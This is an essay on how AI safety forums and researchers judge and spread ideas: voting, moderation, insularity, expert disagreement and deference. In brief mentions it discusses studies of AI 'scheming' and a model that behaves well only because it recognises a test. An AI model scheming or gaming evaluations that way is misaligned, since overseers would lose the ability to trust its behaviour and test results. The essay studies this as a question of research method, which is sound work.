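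Many of the most controversial posts criticised organisations, norms or individual people. This fits the groupthink charge, but several of the best-received posts also criticised ideas and institutions. The user had not read most of the controversial posts and suggested that some might simply have been written carelessly. Average controversy had also fallen since 2018, but one reader pointed out a quirk in the calculation. A post with 50 upvotes and no downvotes scores 0, while a single downvote raises the score to 1.08, so the average may mostly reflect how many posts received any downvotes. The analysis did not look at AI separately.

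Raw scores can also mislead readers who compare posts from different years. Until late 2018, every vote on the EA Forum was worth 1 point. The forum then introduced strong votes and gave some users' normal votes more weight, but it apparently never adjusted the old scores. One author said that one of their 2015 posts had stayed at around 10 points for most of its life, then drifted up to 59 under the new system. A critical post from 2016 might therefore look unpopular beside a recent one even if readers had liked it just as much.

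On AI in particular, people cite individual cases. One newcomer to the EA Forum found the most popular posts much alike, then posted an argument that AI is already unsafe because it learns from unsafe humans. The post lost points within hours. By contrast, a LessWrong user pointed to a post that offered a bet against the early arrival of powerful AI and had more than three times the karma of anything else published that day. Neither case shows how the forums usually treat dissent, since the first post may have been weak and the second unusually good.

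The groupthink charge rests on argument and anecdote, and so does most of the defence. Some users have suggested ways to test the charge. Rían O'M proposed checking whether the most popular posts match the views of the users with the most karma. He doubted that they would, since those users disagree with one another. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, had the second-highest karma on the EA Forum and was among the fiercest critics of the movement's main funder. Edo Arad wanted to know how much of the karma on popular posts comes from users whose votes have only the basic strength. Outsiders can see a post's total but not who voted for it, so only the forums' staff could recount the scores with one point per voter.

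## How forums decide who is heard and what counts as a result

Readers can only vote on what moderators have let onto a site. The Alignment Forum reserves full membership for researchers whom its existing members trust. LessWrong lets anyone register, but a moderator reads each newcomer's first contribution before other users can see it. Critics outside these sites worry that a popular post can pass for an established result without the checks a journal would apply.

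### Membership of the Alignment Forum

In 2021 the Alignment Forum had between 50 and 100 full members from organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and their collaborators. According to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, members can post and comment without review, and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Because members can promote posts, the team required more for membership than working on alignment professionally. It generally offers a place only once several members are excited about a person's work. A moderator once described the usual routes as writing good comments on LessWrong, attending certain events, or having done alignment work that the moderator already knew and liked.

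Non-members can submit a post directly to the AI Alignment Forum, or publish it on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes it. *This is how submissions work for non-members of the AI Alignment Forum* promises a decision within three days and at least one sentence explaining any rejection. The submitted post appears on LessWrong during the review and stays there even if it is rejected, so a rejected author still has readers but lacks the Forum's endorsement.

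In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, an author complained about a "long and opaque process" that ended in a refusal. The author had helped summarise 70 papers on interpretable machine learning. The summaries appeared on the Forum under the author's name, but the author could not answer comments there. A member of the team replied that the author could answer on LessWrong, and that someone would usually copy a relevant reply across within a day. A critic predicted that other researchers would react badly when they learned they had to go through a forum about rationality to discuss alignment. One commenter recalled that in 2018 basically everyone in the field had read LessWrong's core essays, so the founders had less reason to worry about this then.

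### LessWrong's rules for newcomers

LessWrong's moderators still expect new posters to know the basics of the site's approach to reasoning, which Yudkowsky set out in about 700 blog posts known as the Sequences. *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, from about 2023, suggests starting with a selection of 50.

Newcomers who write about AI face "particularly high standards". Moderators may reject a post about AI if they do not find it especially valuable and its author does not seem to have tried to understand the site's culture. Newcomers can dispute a common view on the site, but their posts are more likely to be approved if they answer the arguments already made there. A machine-learning professor who thinks the fear of extinction is baseless could therefore need weeks of reading before a first post.

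The moderators put rejected submissions on a public page, without the authors' names, so that others can check their decisions. Journals rarely do this. A researcher could use the page to test whether moderators reject submissions from sceptics of AI risk more readily than equally weak submissions from writers who share the site's concerns.

New users also face limits on how often they can write. As of January 2025, according to *pro tips for commenting on LessWrong*, anyone with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day and two posts a week, though a notice to new commenters mentions only one post. Anyone with −1 karma or below could write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Raemon, the moderator who designed the limits, began considering them because the team was spending about 20 minutes a day reviewing posts by new or downvoted users. The limits seemed more urgent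 after Yudkowsky's article in *Time* magazine brought many people to the site in April 2023.

Further limits depend on the total karma of a user's last 20 posts and comments, and at first these could affect established users too. In one user's example, someone writes 18 comments that earn 2 points each, then takes the unpopular side of a heated argument and gets −19 for each of two comments. The total is 36 − 38 = −2, low enough to trigger a limit. Another user complained that their last 20 comments went back months, so they could hardly slow down any further. Raemon had required several different people to downvote a user before the stricter limits applied, but conceded that this was poor protection. People who write a lot collect a few downvoters even when most readers like their work, and one strong downvote can then trigger a limit. The team has since restricted these limits to users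 whose overall karma is negative.

Raemon also responded to the complaint that the limits punish dissent. In Raemon's experience, good posts that challenge the site's consensus tend to get more karma than good posts that support it. For years the most upvoted post on LessWrong was Holden Karnofsky's criticism of the institute that is now MIRI. But Raemon thought that weak comments usually gain a little karma if they agree with the consensus and lose a little if they don't. If that is right, the limits widen this gap. A mediocre newcomer who agrees with most readers soon has more than 5 karma and can comment freely, while a dissenter who writes no worse drops below zero and can comment only once a day while trying to improve.

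### Text written with AI

In early 2026 LessWrong changed its rules on text from large language models (LLMs). Under the old guideline, users had to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing, leave out anything they had not verified, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the team admits that the last requirement amounted to a ban, which it enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

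Under the new rule, authors must put "LLM output" in a marked block that names the model. That term covers text that a model wrote, even if a person edited it, and text by a person that a model substantially revised. The rule exempts light editing by a model, computer code, and facts or arguments that a person found with a model's help and then put in their own words. Software now rejects posts from established users as well as newcomers if the posts score too high on a test for AI-written text. The team describes its policy for first-time authors as closer to a complete ban.

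The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as the author's testimony. If someone asks an author why they are so confident about a claim, the author should not have to reply that a model wrote the sentence. This matters in arguments about AI risk because they depend heavily on personal judgement. A reader who reads that a researcher "was surprised" by an experiment will take this as evidence about what the researcher expected, but a model may have made up the surprise.

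Neel Nanda objected that the rule would force him to label several widely read posts as AI-written, because he dictates drafts, has a model turn them into prose in his own style, and then edits the result. The moderators replied that his posts were fine, and one said their detector had given them a score of zero. They also offered to check other authors' posts before publication. Nanda got a personal ruling within the discussion, whereas an unknown researcher who worked the same way would first have to get past the detector and the moderator who reviews newcomers. The team does allow people who do not write fluent English to write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation.

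### How a community sustains its beliefs

The forums do not choose their writers only through rules. People also find them through friends, courses and jobs, and Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how these routes fit together in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They treat AI safety as an *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They trace the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas, then examine four "sites" where people develop and spread them:

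- **Community-building,** through web forums and career advice.
- **Forecasting** of when advanced AI will arrive and what it will do.
- **Research papers** on AI safety.
- **Prize competitions,** which pay for work on questions the community considers important.

Ahmed and colleagues claim that these activities reinforce one another. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and discovers forums where people debate the future of humanity. The student takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Forecasts of imminent danger give such a student a reason to change career, and the student's new colleagues take those forecasts seriously. Prizes can then attract more people to answer the community's questions. Ahmed and colleagues add that money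 from the FTX Future Fund strengthened many of these organisations in 2022, and that members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence how others think about AI.

This account fits the surveys, in which people recruited through the effective altruism network tend to give higher estimates of risk. This pattern does not show that the network produced their beliefs, because people who already fear AI have more reason to join. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth, so their study cannot show that AI safety is unusually self-reinforcing. Cancer researchers also have career advisers, prizes and shared reading, but unlike AI safety researchers, they can disprove a popular theory by observing whether patients get better.

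The notes to *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, a podcast interview, make the harsher claim that the field is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". They also say much of it is rooted in American hostility to China. That describes people who want the United States to build AGI first, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly, since they want every country to stop. The point about urgency is more persuasive. Someone who expects AGI within two years has little time to write for journals, so they hear less from outsiders who might dispute the forecast.

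### A forum post and a refereed paper

The Alignment Forum's founders thought a good forum could serve the field better than journals. They hoped to combine immediate publication and easy sharing with "distributed rating of quality", their equivalent of peer review. The table compares a typical forum post with a typical refereed paper.

| | Forum post | Refereed paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Immediate on LessWrong for established users, and up to three days for an outsider's submission to the Alignment Forum | At least three months even at the fastest conferences, according to Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research |
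| **Who checks it** | Anyone who chooses to read it | A few reviewers whom an editor selects |
| **Criticism** | Public, under the post, with no closing date | Often private, and mostly over once the editor accepts the paper |
| **Correction** | The author can edit the text at any time | The author publishes a correction or a new version |
| **Standard of proof** | Whatever convinces readers | Whatever convinces the reviewers and editor |

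Forums are faster and more open than journals. Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list after two weeks, and anyone could read both posts and join the argument. A journal's reviewers might have asked both men to remove the speculation that made the exchange interesting. A forum author can also correct a mistake within minutes, though people who have already cited the post may not notice.

Nobody is obliged to check a forum post. It can get a hundred upvotes from readers who liked its conclusion but never worked through its argument, and a difficult mathematical post may get no comments. In *An Alignment Journal*, a plan for a new peer-reviewed journal, the managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay say that forums review work unevenly because attention follows trends and hype. Journals and conferences at least assign somebody to read each paper, though the reading may be poor. Transformer's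 *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that overworked academics increasingly leave unpaid reviewing to ChatGPT, and that the machine-learning conference ICML has published a statement condemning the practice.

Both kinds of publication may set too low a standard for claims about safety. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that most AI research shows what a system can do, whereas safety researchers must show what it will not do, even when someone tries to provoke it. They must also show that it does not behave well only because it has recognised a test. A success rate of 99.9 per cent would satisfy most developers, but the other 0.1 per cent may include the dangerous failures. Navaie draws an analogy with aircraft engineers, who aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but does not set that figure as a target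 because nobody has comparable data on failures of advanced AI. The general principle is that evidence should be stronger where a failure would be worse and harder to reverse.

Navaie registered a plan to assess at least 30 alignment papers, with two people coding each. So far he has published a pilot of ten papers, which he coded alone. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about safety testing, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness.

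| What Navaie looked for | Papers that had it |
|---|---|
| Results for worst cases or deliberate attacks | 4 of 10 |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 of 10 |
| Discussion of remaining risks or limitations | 9 of 10 |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 |

None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is tiny, Navaie's 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of papers that cite any such check runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. When none of *n* papers does, the upper end of this Wilson interval is 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84), so it would fall to about 11 per cent if the full study of 30 papers also found none.

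Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. His measure makes this conclusion less secure than the interval suggests. A paper that reports a new result can seldom cite a replication, because other teams usually attempt one only after reading the paper. Searching for later studies that tested each claim would be a fairer check. The pilot also had no comparison group of ordinary machine-learning papers, which may be verified no more often. Navaie coded only papers, so the pilot can't show whether forum posts with open comment sections get more scrutiny than these papers or much less.

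Riedel and MacKinlay want their journal to combine the two systems. They plan to pay reviewers, credit them by name, and publish a "reviewer abstract" with each accepted paper, in which a reviewer explains what the paper contributes, who should read it and what its weaknesses are. They would start with theoretical work that needs a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but has little chance at conferences, for instance because it does not improve a score on a standard test. Their advisers include Geoffrey Irving and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They admit that the journal could fail by wasting researchers' time or becoming one more contest for status. They promise to publish figures on its speed and on how satisfied authors are.

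### The dispute over insularity

Transformer argues that safety researchers avoided the slowness of universities but lost much of the outside scrutiny and public trust that universities provide. Many of them share funders, offices, friends and partners in the San Francisco area or London. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Transformer is part of the same network, since Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

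Researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore academic conferences and rediscover existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and allied funders. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this work. That could mean the critics were right, but it also suggests that an insular field can reconsider a fashionable agenda.

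A more serious charge is that a small group of authors who already expect AI to be dangerous could read too much into a chatbot's behavior. The researchers who raised this concern compared studies of "scheming", where AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers wanted to find language and so read too much into what the animals did. They took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted experts to be more careful for that reason. Outside reviewers would help because they have less of a stake in finding scheming, though those who think the idea is absurd could be too quick to dismiss evidence for it.

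Many academics distrust the field. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared the old attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to convert them to a religion. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, has written on LessWrong that some established researchers see its users as overconfident people who know little. If such researchers dismiss a sound argument because they found it on a forum, publishing there has a drawback even when the forum's discussion is excellent.

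Defenders of the forums answer that researchers had nowhere else to discuss the subject. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, and that much of the thinking about it was "still informally written". They suggested that science-fiction stereotypes had put academics off, and that computer scientists had no tradition of writing about the harm their work might do. If researchers had waited for journals to take an interest, some of the ideas that companies now test might have taken years longer to reach them.

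This is good evidence that the ideas developed outside journals, but not that journals had refused them. Krueger later asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They tended to give reasons other than rejection by an editor: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy. Some academics also worked on the subject. Bostrom published his thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips in a philosophy paper in 2003, and Stuart Russell founded a centre for safe AI at Berkeley in 2016.

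The defence was therefore stronger in 2010 than it is now, when Saphra describes AI safety as a "super, super hot topic" among students. Speed is still a good argument for posting on forums, because a paper about a model may come out after the company has replaced that model. Hobbhahn says that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere. An author could post such a result on a forum at once and submit it to a journal afterwards, which would take the author more time but not delay anyone's access to it.

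Much safety research also takes place inside AI companies, which decide what becomes public. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that most of their comments had nothing to do with rigour. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks. A count of the published results for and against a danger may therefore miss papers that a company held back or that an employee never bothered to write.

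### Whether researchers can share too much

People who complain about insularity assume that a close-knit group is more likely to agree on something false. The philosopher Kevin Zollman examined a version of this idea in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a model he adapted from economics. The scientists in the model are honest and differ only in whose results they see, and the model leaves out friendships, funders and fashions.

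Suppose a group of scientists must choose between two drugs. Everyone knows that the old one works half the time. The new one is either slightly better or slightly worse, and nobody knows which. In each round, every scientist gives some patients whichever drug they think is better. They then look at their own results and those of their neighbours in the network, update their beliefs by the rules of probability, and choose again. They learn only from trials of the new drug, because they already know how well the old one works.

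For example, suppose the new drug works 60 per cent of the time if it is better and 40 per cent if it is worse. Each success multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A scientist who begins 60 per cent confident in the new drug has odds of 1.5. If they see two more failures than successes, the odds fall to 1.5 ÷ 2.25, or about 0.67, which is a probability of 40 per cent, so they go back to the old drug.

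Now imagine six such scientists who all see one another's results. A good drug will sometimes do badly in the first round, and if the pooled results contain two more failures than successes, all six abandon it. With no further tests, they never discover the mistake. If the six instead form a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, bad luck in one part of the ring may leave the others confident. They keep testing, and their results can gradually persuade the ones who gave up to return to the drug. Pooling everyone's results makes a misleading total less likely, but all six act on that total when it is wrong. In Zollman's simulations, densely connected groups agreed sooner but were less often right than sparsely connected ones.

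*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, tests how far this result depends on the model's parameters. They found the effect only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, few trials per round and a very small difference between the two options. In easier cases, a dense network was about as reliable as a sparse one and reached the answer faster. So the model does not justify a general rule that scientists should communicate less.

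Alignment research resembles the hard case in Zollman's model in some respects. Several of its agendas have only a few people, and evidence about which one will work arrives slowly. If everyone working on an agenda reads the same discouraging forum post, they could all give up on a good idea in the same week. But the model assumes that scientists can recognise a success, and alignment researchers have no accepted test of success. They therefore cannot correct one another as Zollman's scientists do, however their network is arranged.

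Zollman also found, in a 2010 paper, that stubbornness can have the same effect as a sparse network. If scientists start with strong and differing opinions, some keep testing the unpopular option even when everyone shares results. The long disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano may help the field in this way, even if one of them is badly wrong, provided that people keep working on both approaches.

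### The argument on X

X, formerly Twitter, connects safety researchers with many people who never visit LessWrong, including academics, politicians and technology executives. It also influences which research gets noticed. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen the big machine-learning papers on the platform before the conference. He thought that if researchers' standing depends on "how many Twitter likes you get", they have less reason to submit their work for review.

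A standard post on X is limited to 280 characters, though paying users can write more. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent fits in that space, but the six premises behind it don't, and readers who see only the number can't tell whether they disagree with him about timing, technology or politics. Someone can spread an argument over many posts, but other users can share any one of them without the rest.

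The shorthand "doomer" can mean that a person thinks catastrophe is likely, wants to stop AI development, or is a gloomy fanatic. People apply it to both Yudkowsky and Amodei, and could easily apply it to Christiano too, which would hide his disagreements with Yudkowsky. People who want to avoid the label also have a reason to keep quiet about moderate concerns.

There is some evidence that brevity makes arguments worse. Kokil Jaidka, Alvin Zhou and Yphtach Lelkes compared replies to American politicians before and after Twitter doubled its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. Replies became less uncivil, more polite and more constructive, but also less empathetic and respectful. In a study of 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress, Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden (2021) found that each additional word referring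 to the opposing political side was associated with 67 per cent higher odds of the post being shared.

These studies concerned party politics, where people already know which side they are on. Many researchers hold views on AI that fit neither the "doomer" nor the "accelerationist" camp. For example, some respondents to Field's survey thought that catastrophe was worth worrying about but that the risks were generally overstated. A post that attacks either camp may spread faster than one that explains such a position, but neither study measured this for AI.

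## Why newcomers find it hard to tell who is right

Newcomers to AI safety soon meet qualified people who contradict each other. Hinton thinks AI could well kill everyone, while LeCun dismisses the idea. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) called this the novice/2-expert problem in *Experts*. His novice either has no opinions on the subject or isn't confident enough in them to use them in choosing between the experts, and must decide before having time to become an expert. Goldman asked whether this novice can still have good grounds for trusting one expert more than the other.

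The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined five kinds of evidence that novices can use to decide which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He concluded that these sometimes help, but that the decision is often still daunting. All five are harder to use on questions about AI catastrophe than for a broken car or an illness, where the novice can see whether the expert's remedy works.

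### The arguments

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a novice cannot check whether it is true, and *exoteric* if a novice can. Arguments about AI contain both kinds. Anyone can check that Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. Christiano's claim that training would weed out a system that hides its abilities is esoteric, and even specialists dispute it. Novices also struggle to judge how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, even when they understand the evidence.

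Goldman suggests that novices can judge such cases indirectly. An expert who repeatedly answers her opponent's points, while her own go unanswered, probably knows more, even if the novice cannot tell whether her answers are correct. Goldman distinguishes this from debating skill and warns that quick, smooth replies can come from coaching.

Forums preserve whole exchanges, which makes it easier for newcomers to judge people by how well they answer objections. But this method favours people who have spent years on the subject. Yudkowsky has been answering objections since about 2000, whereas a professor of machine learning who hears his argument for the first time may have no reply ready, even if a good one exists.

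Yudkowsky and Soares complain on their book's website, in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, that some eminent scientists dismiss the concerns without offering much of a counterargument. This may be true of some critics, but Christiano has argued his case at length, and so have Narayanan and Kapoor. A newcomer who knows only the book and some dismissive posts on X would conclude that the book's critics have no answer to it.

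Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers to compare the arguments for themselves. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) calls this approach extremely unpromising for novices in general, because training gives experts a large advantage. The objection has less force for AI risk, since no one's training includes experience of an AI takeover. Outsiders can notice an ambiguous word or a missing step, as readers did when they questioned how Bensinger's survey defined a catastrophe. But they can seldom tell whether experts already know about the apparent flaw and have a good answer to it.

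### How many experts agree

Siding with the majority seems natural but may mislead, because agreement counts as extra evidence only if the people who agree would have noticed a mistake. Goldman argues that a guru with a thousand devoted followers is no more likely to be right than a guru with ten.

He shows this with the rules of probability, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose an expert has an 80 per cent chance of believing a claim if it is true and 20 per cent if it is false. A novice who is 50 per cent confident in the claim should become 80 per cent confident on learning that the expert believes it. If a second, equally reliable expert has reached the same view independently, the novice's confidence should rise to 94 per cent. But if the second expert believes whatever the first one does, he will agree with her whether or not the claim is true, so the novice should stay at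 80 per cent.

The second expert's agreement adds nothing even if he is not a devoted follower and adopts the first expert's opinions only 40 per cent of the time, as long as he does so regardless of whether they are correct. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. The second expert's agreement adds something only if he is more likely to agree when she is right than when she is wrong. If he agrees 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 60 per cent of the time when she is wrong, the novice's confidence that she is right should rise from 80 to about 86 per cent.

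TsviBT, a LessWrong user who worked on decision theory, gives a first-hand account of such deference in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). When people asked him in 2016 why he had chosen the subject, he explained how it might help researchers control AI systems. He now wishes he had said that he chose it mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it. He thinks many people who deferred to Yudkowsky put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI. He also thinks the consensus that AGI will arrive within a decade is weaker than it looks, because many people who repeat it have no reasons of their own.

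A standard formula estimates how much shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. Suppose *n* experts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. If each expert's error has a variance of σ², the error of their average has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. With *m* independent experts it would be σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts to which the group is equivalent:

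effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty experts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 20 ÷ 10.5, or about two.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts count as | 20 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These correlations are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones for opinions about AI. But the table shows that adding experts soon stops helping much. A group's effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, however large the group is. For example, five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 have a higher effective number than a thousand whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

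Safety researchers who learned the subject from the same posts probably share some errors. But academics who doubt the danger also share teachers, conferences and habits of thought, so a newcomer who discounts only the safety researchers' views for this reason is inconsistent. Agreement is also not necessarily a sign of shared error, because people who have all read the same sound argument will agree too.

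Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can be at least partly independent. The second person can use separate evidence, or can look for flaws in the first person's reasons before accepting them. Christiano did the latter with Yudkowsky's list. Because he rejected so much of it, his agreement that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity is stronger evidence for a newcomer than the same statement from someone who accepts the whole list. Narayanan and Kapoor's agreement with *AI 2027* that alignment is unsolved is informative for the same reason.

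### Who vouches for the experts

Novices usually choose a doctor by credentials, which show that other doctors have approved the doctor's training. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who use the methods and accept the facts that the examiners consider fundamental. Credentials are therefore most useful when the whole profession agrees on those fundamentals.

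AI researchers with the best-known credentials disagree. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, but Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe and LeCun does not. The prize rewarded their work on building AI systems, which may not qualify anyone to predict how governments or future machines will behave. Yudkowsky has no such credential, but he has thought about the danger for longer than almost anyone. High karma and membership of the Alignment Forum also reflect other people's judgment, but those people tend to share many of the same assumptions.

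A newcomer who decides to trust "the experts" must first decide which kind of expertise matters, as a LessWrong user argues in *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* (2026). Following superforecasters gives most weight to a record of accurate prediction, while following the heads of AI companies gives most weight to inside information. The typical machine-learning professor may have thought about AI timelines for only twenty minutes. The user concludes that no way of choosing whom to defer to is neutral.

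### Interests and biases

Goldman thinks a novice should favour an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. He cites a 1999 analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. A gap that large would make most readers more careful, although the companies might have chosen to fund studies of more promising drugs.

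Every side in the AI safety debate has an interest in the outcome. Employees of AI companies may become rich if the public thinks the technology is safe enough to use. Many researchers who warn about catastrophe depend on funders who share their concern, and could find it harder to get grants if they decided that the danger was small. Academic critics compete with both groups for money and attention. It can also be unclear which position serves someone's interests. When Amodei calls for a global slowdown, he seems to be arguing against his own company's interests, but a slowdown could also protect a leading company from its rivals.

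Goldman warns that a bias can affect an entire research community. Its members may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders because they need funding, so a novice who asks several of them will hear the same exaggeration each time. Experts who are financially independent can still have other biases. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. People who resign from an AI company to warn the public, as Coxon did, give some evidence that they are sincere, but they can still be wrong.

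### Track records

Goldman thinks past success may be a novice's best evidence. He gives the example of someone who says in 2000 that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 can't check this, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day can. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, novices can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that astronomers know something novices don't. They can then extend some of that trust to the astronomer's students.

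Newcomers will find it hard to judge forecasters by whether their predictions of an AI catastrophe come true. If one does, newcomers may not survive to give the forecaster credit. If the date passes safely, the forecaster loses some credibility, but often very little. Suppose a newcomer trusts two forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent while the other puts it at 1 per cent. After ten safe years, which the first forecaster thought 90 per cent likely and the second 99 per cent, the newcomer should favour the second by only 1.1 to one. Even if the first forecast had been 70 per cent, the ratio would be only 3.3 to one.

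Newcomers can look at smaller predictions instead. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, judged Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technological risks fairly mixed at best. One example was Yudkowsky's earlier confidence that AI progress would be extremely abrupt, happen in one place and need little computing power. Garfinkel was especially worried about new members of the effective altruism community, who may be inclined to defer to famous people and may not know how much opinions vary. He added in a comment that newcomers tended to know about Yudkowsky's positive contributions but not the negative side of his record.

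Garfinkel described his examples as cherry-picked, so they cannot show how often Yudkowsky has been right, but they do show that a newcomer who has heard only about Yudkowsky's successes has an incomplete picture. Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that someone who explores a new subject will make more mistakes than someone who waits for others to study it first. That is a good reason to read his ideas, but a weaker reason to adopt his probability estimates.

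Someone who is good at one task may not be good at another. In the discussion of *The problem of graceful deference*, Wei Dai, another long-standing LessWrong user, suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to the AI safety problem but that people had wrongly trusted him to choose the field's strategy. Dai thought Yudkowsky had overestimated how fast a small team could progress and had neglected risks other than takeover by misaligned AI. TsviBT replied that explaining the background so well was strong evidence of good strategic judgement. Both had followed Yudkowsky's work closely, yet they disagreed about what his record showed.

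Forecasting tournaments provide more systematic records, but these say little about whether a very capable system would try to take power.

### Deferring and forming one's own view

Everyone defers on most subjects, meaning they adopt a view because someone they trust holds it. Nobody has time to check the evidence about medicine, tariffs and bridge design. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* summarises the usual case for deferring. Experts have information that outsiders lack, averages of many forecasts often beat individual ones, and people who know little about a subject are also bad at judging their own reasoning about it. An outsider who works everything out from first principles may reach a logical but absurd conclusion.

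Shared errors weaken the case for averaging expert estimates less than they weaken the case for majority counting. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of an average of twenty experts is still about 28 per cent smaller than a single expert's. Most newcomers would presumably do worse than a single expert. The average is therefore a sensible starting point for someone who has to give a number today, even if it is much less reliable than an average of twenty independent opinions would be.

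Newcomers can't simply defer to AI experts, because the experts disagree. The same LessWrong user once half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around whichever forecaster came up. The user had spent a lot of time asking whose judgement to trust and very little on AI itself, which felt humble and rigorous but never produced a view. The user also came to see that people who copy a forecast without its reasons don't know how to change it when new evidence arrives.

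*How and why should I form my own views about AI safety?*, an entry in an online guide, says the standard advice for aspiring researchers, policymakers and grantmakers is to form an *inside view*, a model of how AI could cause harm and what might prevent it. According to the guide, people without one may spend years on work that does not matter, or do harm despite good intentions. This advice is more convincing for researchers, who make hundreds of choices that depend on details of the problem, than for someone who only wants to decide how to vote and may only need to know roughly how worried informed people are.

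Deference can also distort the opinions that other people rely on. Three researchers might, by their own reasoning, put the risk at 30, 6 and 6 per cent, an average of 14. Out of respect for the first, the second moves halfway towards 30 and reports 18. A newcomer who averages the reported figures then gets 18 per cent instead of 14, because the first researcher's opinion has counted one and a half times. The second researcher may have been right to move, but the original 6 would have been more useful to the newcomer.

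TsviBT proposes that people say when they are deferring. A listener who hears "I think so mainly because Yudkowsky does" can check whether Yudkowsky does think so and then examine his reasons. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) adds that admitting deference can make discussion easier, because someone who has named the source of their opinion can explore arguments for and against it without pretending that the opinion depends on those arguments.

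In an earlier post, *Dangers of deference* (2023), TsviBT argued that just telling people to defer less would not work, because the world is too complicated and people need to coordinate. One reader thought deferring less was still good advice for the typical effective altruist, if not for the typical person, and wanted people to treat deference as temporary. In the 2025 discussion, Dai went further and said he thought anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on its main strategic questions first. TsviBT answered that each of those questions could take a career to master, and that he could not have become an expert on them when he was just starting out.

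In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) recommends a compromise that suits newcomers better, which is to keep a map of the argument that marks the steps one is taking on faith. A newcomer mapping Carlsmith's premises might have read enough to accept that companies will want to build very capable AI, but still rely on Carlsmith for how hard alignment is and on superforecasters for whether people could recover from a failure. If the superforecasters later changed their minds, the newcomer would know which probability to revise. The map would also show which step was worth studying next.

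### What one evening of argument changed

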